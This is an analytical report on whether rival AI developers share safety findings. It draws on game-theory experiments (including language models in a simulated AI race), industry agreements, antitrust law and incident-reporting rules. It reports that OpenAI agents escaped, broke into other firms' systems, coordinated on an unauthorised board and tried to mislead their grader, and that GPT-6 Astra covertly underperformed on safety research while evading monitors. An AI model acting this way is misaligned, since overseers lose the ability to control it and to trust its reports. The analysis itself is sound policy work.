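Players in these experiments might defect because they doubt their partners. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that doubt in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having participants play 24 games against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 120, 75, 30 and 15, so the threshold for the weight was (120 − 75)/(120 − 30) = 0.5. A player earns most on average by cooperating in every round if the weight is above 0.5, and by never cooperating if it is below 0.5. Each participant played four games at each of six weights.

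Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice every time. In a second experiment with longer games, 3 of 101 students did. This is a strict standard over dozens of choices, but even when a few errors were allowed, the proportion stayed at or below 8%.

Most people took the weight into account, but they responded gradually rather than at a sharp threshold. In the first group of students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at a weight of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7. At 0.4, more than half cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more. At 0.7, about a quarter defected in the first round against an opponent certain to return their cooperation, so doubt about other people can't be the only reason cooperation fails.

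More than half of the participants in each group also cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game. This gained them nothing, because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. Between 69% and 78% of each group cooperated for some rounds and then defected in at least one game, apparently hoping that the current round would be the last. This was usually a mistake, since the chance of ending was the same after every round, so any reason to cooperate in the first round still applied in later ones. In the first experiment, this pattern became more common with practice.

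Executives who feel that a race must be nearly over could make the same mistake and stop sharing too soon. But in AI the chance of a decisive end may really rise over time, so a developer that stopped sharing might be right, and its rivals would have trouble telling whether it was.

### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave a repeated game the story of a technology race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. A company also earned something each round:

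| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so the average was nine rounds. The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it equally. But the winner, or each company in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a company that played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk if it won.

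Two companies that always play safe each earn 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 on average. Two that always play unsafe each earn 9 × 2 + 50 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The table gives A's expected payoffs if each company makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Only A unsafe (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Only A safe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
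| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At a maximum risk of 10% there is no dilemma, because both companies do better if both play unsafe. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups faced a maximum risk in that range.

Companies could also change their choice from round to round, which makes steady safety harder to sustain than the table suggests. When the prize depends only on who is ahead, a company that plays unsafe once and safe thereafter finishes half a step ahead of a rival that is always safe and takes the whole prize. This can yield a far higher payoff than playing unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the single unsafe round carries a 10% risk of a setback, and the company's expected payoff is about 99, compared with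 59 for staying safe throughout.

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants played unsafe 56% of the time after the first round, both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with 90%. Their attitude to risk, measured with a choice among gambles, barely predicted how they would race. Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions, registered in advance, were that people would play safe more often at the higher risk and that attitude to risk would predict unsafe play.

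The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. Its members played unsafe 64% of the time. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics. So a rule change that cut the payoff from mutual unsafe play from 61 to 7 had at most a modest effect on what people did.

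The rival's previous move mattered more. Across 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, participants were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had done so in the round before (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association). For participants who had played safe themselves and were in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A participant who would play unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe one.

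Fernández Domingos and Han did not predict in advance that players would match the other player's last move, and the size of the effect depends on the method. When they used the type of analysis they had registered, which gave each pair its own underlying level of unsafe play, the coefficient was 0.282 (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Still, people commonly match the other player's last move in ordinary repeated dilemmas too, which makes this the most believable result in the study.

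The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). This association was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Among those who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of an unsafe choice.

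The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to play unsafely, because only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback. A real developer that neglects safety while trailing can still have an accident, and the accident may harm others. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game leaves out shared harm.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same two-company race. They tested seven models, of which five came from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines, and collected 60 playing histories from each. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the average rates of unsafe play were:

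- GPT-5-nano: 17%
- Claude Sonnet 5: 22%
- Claude Opus 5: 33%
- GPT-5.4-nano: 54%
- people: 56%
- the three Gemini models: 73% to 83%

GPT-5.4-nano comes very close to the human average, but it doesn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program for each group to predict the next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the weight in those predictions for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano.

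People also varied much more than any one model did. A clustering program found eleven common patterns in the 760 histories, and people showed all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's.

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did. It played unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. Two companies choosing together to maximise their payoffs would do nearly the same, since mutual unsafe play is slightly better for both at 10% and far worse at 90%. GPT-5-nano played mostly safe at every level of risk, even where this left both companies slightly worse off.

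Playing against a copy makes safe play look more successful than it might otherwise be. A model that always plays safe meets a partner that does the same, which is the perfect assortment in which cooperators do best. Against a different model, it could lose nearly every race. These results therefore show how a model plays against itself, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if rival developers delegated their choices to different models.

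The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models played. For each model on which Pham and colleagues tried the full range of wordings, describing the company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, a measured taste for risk had almost no connection with unsafe play. A company that let a model make these choices would largely set the policy itself by writing the instructions.

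It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. More capable models would probably do much better, but they could still make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

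Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of companies increased. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five companies, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

### Simulated companies in short and long races

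Both studies took their race from a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built in *To regulate or not* to find out when companies would neglect safety. In the model, 100 simulated companies race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. There are three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and tit for tat.

Companies share a benefit of 4 in each round, and safe ones lose 1. Unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that destroys their gains. The first to finish wins 10,000. The outcome depends mainly on the length of the race, which determines whether the prize or the benefit from each round matters more.

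In a short race almost everything depends on the prize. Let r be the risk of a setback for a company that is always unsafe, measure payoffs per unit of time, and count what each of two safe companies earns as 1. Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast, so each earns 1.5(1 − r). A lone unsafe company also takes the whole prize instead of half and earns 3(1 − r), while its safe rival gets nothing. The game then changes with the risk:

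- Below 33%, it is a deadlock, and both companies do better if both are unsafe.
- From 33% to 67%, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 67%, it is a stag hunt.

If half the population is safe and half unsafe, a safe company earns 0.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2.25(1 − r), where r is the risk. Safe companies do better only if r is above about 78%. Han and colleagues therefore identify a "dilemma zone" between 33% and 78%, in which all the companies would be better off if they were all safe, but imitation tends to make them unsafe. In simulations, unsafe companies took over the population at a risk of 60%, while safe and conditional companies took over at 90%.

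In a short race, conditional companies do no better than companies that are always safe. By the time they respond to an unsafe rival, it is half a step ahead, and copying its speed keeps them that far behind until the rival wins. In a long race, a company loses little in one bad round compared with its income from all the others, so retaliation works much as it does in an ordinary repeated dilemma. At a risk of 60%, safe and conditional companies took over in long races.

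Long races can also produce the opposite problem, in which companies stay safe although they would all earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. But they measure welfare by the companies' average payoff, and counting harm to the public would weaken the case for encouraging risk.

The simulation includes a simple form of verification, in which an unsafe company may be found out in any round and then earns nothing for that round. In a long race, a high enough chance of being found out makes unsafe companies rare. When detection is unlikely, conditional companies resist unsafe ones better than always-safe companies do. This reverses when detection is likely, because a conditional company that copies an unsafe rival risks being found out too.

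In a short race the same penalty has little effect. Unsafe companies still took over at a setback risk of 60%, even with a 50% chance of being found out in every round. The race took at most 100 rounds, so a company that lost every round's benefit would have lost at most 400, compared with a prize of 10,000. Even a regulator or a group of rivals that found every violation would have little effect on a company about to win if it could take away only that company's ordinary income.

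Later simulations in this tradition varied incentives, regulations and the differences between companies. Fernández Domingos and Han note that all of these can change how common unsafe behaviour is.

These models describe the behaviour that incentives favour in a population, but people may be slow to adopt it. To compare simulation with experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. With strong selection, the model predicts unsafe play about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, according to the reconstruction by Pham and colleagues. Participants played unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, without the sharp drop the model predicts between 60% and 90%. The model came closer to the human figures only with much weaker selection and more random changes of strategy.

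### From racing to sharing

None of these studies measured whether players would share safety information, and sharing has different payoffs from playing safe in the race. In each round of the experiment, a company that plays safe gives up 1.4 and raises its rival's payoff by 0.4, whatever the rival does, so the pair's combined earnings fall by 1. Playing safe also makes the rival more likely to win the prize. Sharing a finding in the running example raises the pair's combined payoff by 2, so people who often refuse to play safe might be much more willing to share.

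The ordinary repeated dilemmas are closer to sharing safety information in this respect, although they are not framed as being about AI. Their players, like participants in the race, see what their partner did after every round, whereas withheld findings are much harder to see. Since people respond so strongly to the other player's last move, hiding that move could change their behaviour a great deal. They might assume that a silent rival has nothing to share, or they might suspect it of withholding findings and withhold their own.

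The prize in the race was also worth only £2, and each participant decided alone. An AI developer has far more at stake, and its decisions involve executives, lawyers and researchers who may disagree. They might catch one another's arithmetic errors, but a committee can also be quick to match a rival's move. Companies are more likely to show the same tendency to match a rival than to reproduce any particular percentage, because the tendency appears in experiments with quite different payoffs.

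A more direct experiment would give players useful findings at random times, let them share or withhold each one, and show the rival only the findings they share. Comparing this with a version in which the rival also sees the withheld findings would show how much sharing depends on verification.

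## What AI developers have shared, and on what terms

Nobody outside a company can count the findings it withholds, so published cases show that developers share findings, and on what terms, but not how often they withhold them. These cases also lean towards findings that developers lost little by sharing or would have struggled to hide.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main standing arrangement. Since its launch in July 2023, one of its tasks has been to give companies a secure way to exchange information about risks. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what an information-sharing agreement should cover, and every member signed it in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the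 same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives three categories of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning;
- threats to models, such as who is trying to break in and how;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

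The Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity from the three categories, one that usually runs one way, from companies to an authority. The weakness behind an incident would still fall into the first category. The categories also don't mention alignment research, training plans or release dates.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used their sharing arrangement to write guidance and build test sets for requests that could serve either honest research or an attack. The exchanges are confidential, and the Forum's legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property.

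The sender probably loses little by sharing most of this, since keeping a jailbreak secret gives little lasting advantage, as was true of most of the steel minimills' know-how. The members also expect to keep dealing with one another. The arrangement therefore fits the repetition view well. It also fits the shared-interest view, since a public disaster with one company's chatbot could lead to rules for all of them.

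The Forum has published no figures on how much each company shares, so outsiders can't tell whether members reciprocate. One member could be sending hundreds of jailbreaks and another none. According to a LessWrong comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement isn't public and it is unclear how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. Felstead likewise found very few public details of how the exchange works. Members may know more about one another than outsiders do, but they can't see what another company decided not to send.

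The Forum could produce assortment only if it selected members for their record of sharing, and nothing public suggests that it does. It plans to try exchanging information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would spread the benefits more widely but give companies one less reason to join.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum to share signs of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. A web article titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, describes this as a joint defence against Chinese companies. The arrangement shows that competitors can share information when they want to. But all three were protecting their own revenue from outsiders, so it is poor evidence that they would share a finding when doing so hurt them.

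### The joint evaluation of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published the results on the same day. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could test how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused much less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, and that almost all the models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic.

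Neither company had to go first, because the two could compare results before publishing anything. Outsiders could also check much of what they reported, since the models were already on sale and researchers could run similar tests. Few exchanges in this field have met the conditions for stable cooperation so well. But using only released models also limited what each side gave away. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have done so because they feared closer regulatory scrutiny of anything involving unreleased models. A simpler explanation is that unreleased models are trade secrets.

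The companies were in a dispute at the time. Wired reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but had promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Like the aerospace engineers who stopped trading know-how before a big contract, the two companies kept cooperating in one area despite a conflict in another. One exercise between two companies can't show that such cooperation would last, and Google and Meta took no part.

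### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Several have included a clause that loosens the rules if other companies don't adopt similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Document | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival |
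| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google's own adoption of the protocols may depend on theirs |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |

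In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The measures it recommended for the industry still depend on other developers acting too.

These clauses resemble the conditional strategies of a repeated game, but a developer that lowers its own safeguards doesn't deprive the offender of anything, as a tit-for-tat player does by withholding. It does the offender little specific harm and adds to a danger that both face. The clauses mainly protect the developer from the sucker's payoff, the result of being careful alone.

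A player in a stag hunt would want such a clause, but so would one looking for an excuse, so rivals learn little from seeing one. The limits on using it matter more. Suppose the strength of safeguards runs from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 5. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards 5 but would have to stay above it. The rival would gain no excuse to go lower, because OpenAI would still be stricter. Without that floor, OpenAI could drop to 4, the rival could respond by dropping to 3, and so on. The floor fails if each company wrongly believes the other is laxer, an easy mistake when a competitor's safeguards are partly secret.

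These clauses give developers a reason to share some findings, although none of them is about sharing. A company that shows a rival its test results makes it harder for the rival to claim that nobody else is being careful.

OpenAI's charter, by contrast, says that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or say what counts as close, except that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI can therefore always conclude that no rival qualifies. It has not yet had to give anything up under the clause.

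### From the July break-in to "pacing"

The most useful incident report of 2026 described a breach that OpenAI could hardly have kept secret. In July, its agents broke into the systems of other companies, which then had every reason to investigate. About 1,200 agents took part in the escape and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning and its work on the next Astra model.

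OpenAI bore nearly all of that burden, while every developer that runs agents in a closed environment could learn from the account. Other developers did disclose incidents of their own, though less severe ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expressed the shared-interest view when he urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. But OpenAI's openness is weak evidence of what any company would do about a break-out that stayed inside its own network.

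Amodei's essay, published on September 12, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei asked for government help with the second, partly because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.

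Rivals answered the same day, but only Sam Altman made a specific promise in return. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that he agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis also endorsed a version of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

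The companies have kept those promises only in part. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in but argues that neither has given them the full access of an employee, because both have intellectual property to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

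The White House accord of September 29 extended a weaker version of the idea to more companies. Signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so results from two companies may not be comparable. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out standards. Regular meetings make it easier for companies to remember and respond to each other's conduct, even though the accord has no legal force.

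#### A delay that outsiders cannot see

On November 30 Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers this a substantial delay in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

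If so, Anthropic gave up something real. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, but we can't tell from this what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point and a more damaging one, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one.

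There is some evidence that the delay is genuine. Anthropic had already mentioned a postponement of more than a month as a risk to its business in the prospectus it filed in October. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face serious legal trouble, so the statement is more credible there than in an essay.

No rival is known to have matched the delay, but a few days was too little time to expect one to. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every competitor did, which Tech Trenches dismissed as a pledge the company would never have to keep. The November delay doesn't depend on competitors, but Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

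#### Why a developer might go first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why a company might gain by acting before its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and Amodei calls this a race to the top.

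Suppose that in the running example, a developer that shares alone attracts recruits worth 1.5 who would otherwise have joined the other. The lone sharer then gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the withholder gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Sharing is now better whether the other developer shares (2 against 1.5) or withholds (0.5 against 0), so both end up sharing and neither gains any recruits. The same happens whenever the recruits are worth more than 1, even though one developer's gain is the other's loss.

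Recruits can reward a developer only for what they hear about, such as a published safety policy. They won't know that it privately reported a jailbreak to a competitor's security team unless somebody tells them. The race to the top should therefore encourage visible commitments more than it encourages the private exchange of findings. Zvi adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring about it, and so give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. The evidence for the effect is also Amodei's own recollection of conversations with people Anthropic was hiring.

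### Three episodes from late 2026

On November 4 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its model GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On closely matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when staff described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they described it as safety research. OpenAI's monitors had missed most of the underperformance, and the company could not find the exact cause.

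OpenAI told its customers that its flagship model might do poor work without their noticing, and told competitors how to check their own models for the same problem. The benefit to others could be large, because developers increasingly use models to do safety research and might trust poor results. No rival is known to have published the same comparison on its own models since. Outsiders can test the public model with their own pairs of tasks, but they can't check what OpenAI's staff saw in training.

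This episode fits the dominance argument worst. OpenAI could probably have kept the finding to itself, or at least fixed the fault before mentioning it. Concern for a shared danger would explain the decision, and so would a wish to look candid, which was perhaps stronger after July. The two motives would lead to different behavior in the next case, because a developer that shares for its reputation will prefer findings that make it look honest to those that make it look negligent.

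#### The Paris Call

Five days later six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

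Signing has required almost nothing of the companies so far. The Call sets no deadline, so a company that sends its alert after six months complies as fully as one that sends it the next morning, and nobody could show a breach until very late. The signatories are therefore in roughly the same position as players in a prisoner's dilemma who have promised to cooperate but still gain by defecting. In a stag hunt, signing could do more, by persuading each company that the others intend to take part, but two of the largest developers have not signed. If OpenAI warns Anthropic of a fault that Google's models share, the Call does not entitle Google to be told.

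A deadline would be easy to add and would change this considerably, because rivals could then compare the date an incident became known, from a lawsuit or a victim's statement, with the date of the alert.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had informed the US government first. Their statement does not name the algorithms or describe the methods. Both companies said they would move sooner to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect.

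Keeping the methods from the public is not what "withholding" means in the running example. It isn't known whether the two companies showed each other their methods.

Each company had made its discovery separately, so neither had much of an exclusive advantage to protect, and each had little temptation to keep its finding secret. By speaking together, they also avoided having to choose who would alarm the public first. Similarity matters here for a simple reason that doesn't depend on a theory of rational choice. Companies with similar models tend to find the same things, and there is little point in keeping a secret that a rival will soon discover.

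Other developers received less. They now know that such weaknesses exist, which helps anyone deciding where to look, but they don't know where the weaknesses are. Unusually, someone qualified to judge the claim has checked it. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A government can check a finding once its owner has handed it over, but it couldn't have known to ask for this one.

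### How antitrust law may deter sharing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies can't be sure in advance how a court would judge a plan to cooperate.

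The running example shows how much such a doubt could matter. Suppose A thinks that each time it and B share, there is a 5% chance of a judgment that would lower A's payoff by 20. The expected loss of 1 doubles the cost of sharing from 1 to 2, and the continuation weight needed to sustain sharing rises from one third to two thirds. At a 10% chance, the cost rises to 3, which leaves no net gain from mutual sharing, so no amount of repetition can sustain it.

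Felstead sets out several remedies:

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow, time-limited exception for pauses in response to a specific danger.
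- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies could exchange signs of a cyberattack without breaching antitrust law.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with a safe harbour for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though Felstead considers this more onerous.

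If the loss of 20 in the example were triple damages, limiting liability to actual damages would cut the expected loss from 1 to one third, and the weight needed from about 67% to 44%, without giving anyone immunity.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have not replaced them. AI Central reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the consultation in May. In September, Amodei's request for a waiver drew public attention to the subject. The journalist Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that a group of senators had tried earlier in the year to give AI companies a narrow exemption.

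#### Sharing findings and agreeing on speed

Most of that debate was about agreements to slow down, which carry much more legal risk than sharing findings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* bases this distinction on a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Reports of weaknesses, attacks and incidents can closely resemble that kind of information. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are closer to the decisions on which companies compete.

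The Forum's members have been exchanging jailbreaks with their lawyers' approval and without an exemption from antitrust law, so the law evidently doesn't stop that kind of sharing. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. A company that says antitrust law keeps it from sharing but never asks for a meeting probably has other reasons too.

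Warnings about unreleased models are hard to share because they also reveal a developer's plans. A safe harbour would do the most good for these warnings, but it would also be hardest to police.

Companies that talk about slowing down risk being sued. Six days after Amodei's September essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They cited Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and the other executives' public support as signs of an unlawful agreement. The suit may fail, but it shows why lawyers might discourage even open letters. Official guidance binds the agencies and may persuade a court, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

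#### The fear of a cartel

Opponents of an antitrust exemption think it would protect the largest companies more than the public. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

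The worry applies to exchanging findings as well as to agreements on speed. In the earlier example with six members, each gets 14 when all share, while a seventh company outside the group gets nothing. Sharing, rather than skill, is the main reason the members are safer than the seventh company, and they can advertise the difference. They could also write safety standards that they already meet and a smaller firm can't afford to meet. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) observed that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

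Most of the antitrust experts on that panel rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, including quick replies to companies that ask for a review. One objected to any test that weighs safety against lost competition, and doubted that the Supreme Court allows it. This expert cited a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected that justification.

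The two sides' positions are close, at least on findings. A safe harbour could cover technical information about dangers and leave out prices, release dates and the speed of development. It could also require a group that uses it to admit any developer willing to contribute, which would weaken the charge that the group exists to hold back newcomers. However, an open group would be less able to exclude companies that withhold information, and exclusion is one of the few penalties members can impose.

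### What the law requires developers to report

Some incidents are no longer a matter of choice. The main duties send reports to governments.

| Law | What developers must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
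| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in happened during a test and injured nobody, but the agents tried to mislead the program that graded them, so lawyers could argue over whether it counts. A newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would not count.

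California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which would not deter a frontier developer by itself. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. A company that hid an incident would have more to fear from publicity about the violation and from the lawsuits that followed.

Requiring a developer to report incidents to the government can make it easier for that developer to share them with a rival. Suppose A loses 1 by sharing an incident with B, and 0.8 of that loss comes from legal work and embarrassment. If A has to report the incident to the government, it loses the 0.8 whether or not it tells B, so telling B lowers its payoff by only 0.2 more. The continuation weight needed to sustain sharing then falls from one third to one fifteenth.

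The duty to report can also give a developer a reason not to look too closely at a strange result, or not to write it down. The developer may hesitate to discuss a doubtful case with a rival, because the message would prove when it first knew. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer legal protection for voluntary exchanges, including early and informal briefings to government about preliminary findings. This protection would help most if it covered companies that were honestly uncertain about a finding, but not those that failed to report a confirmed danger.

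Companies can also satisfy a duty only on paper. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and Zvi takes this to mean that developers will write one document for the law and another for actual use. Having two documents is not necessarily a sign of bad faith, since a company may reasonably promise less when breaking the promise would be against the law.

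None of these laws requires a developer to warn its competitors. California keeps the reports it receives out of public records and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, once a year from 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to write frankly, but a rival with the same fault may learn of it a year late or not at all. If the state's office passed on the main technical details of each report within days, without the company's name, the rival would get most of the benefit at little further loss to the reporting company. Governments may also begin to exchange warnings. In the second essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, a country that none of the companies' own arrangements cover.
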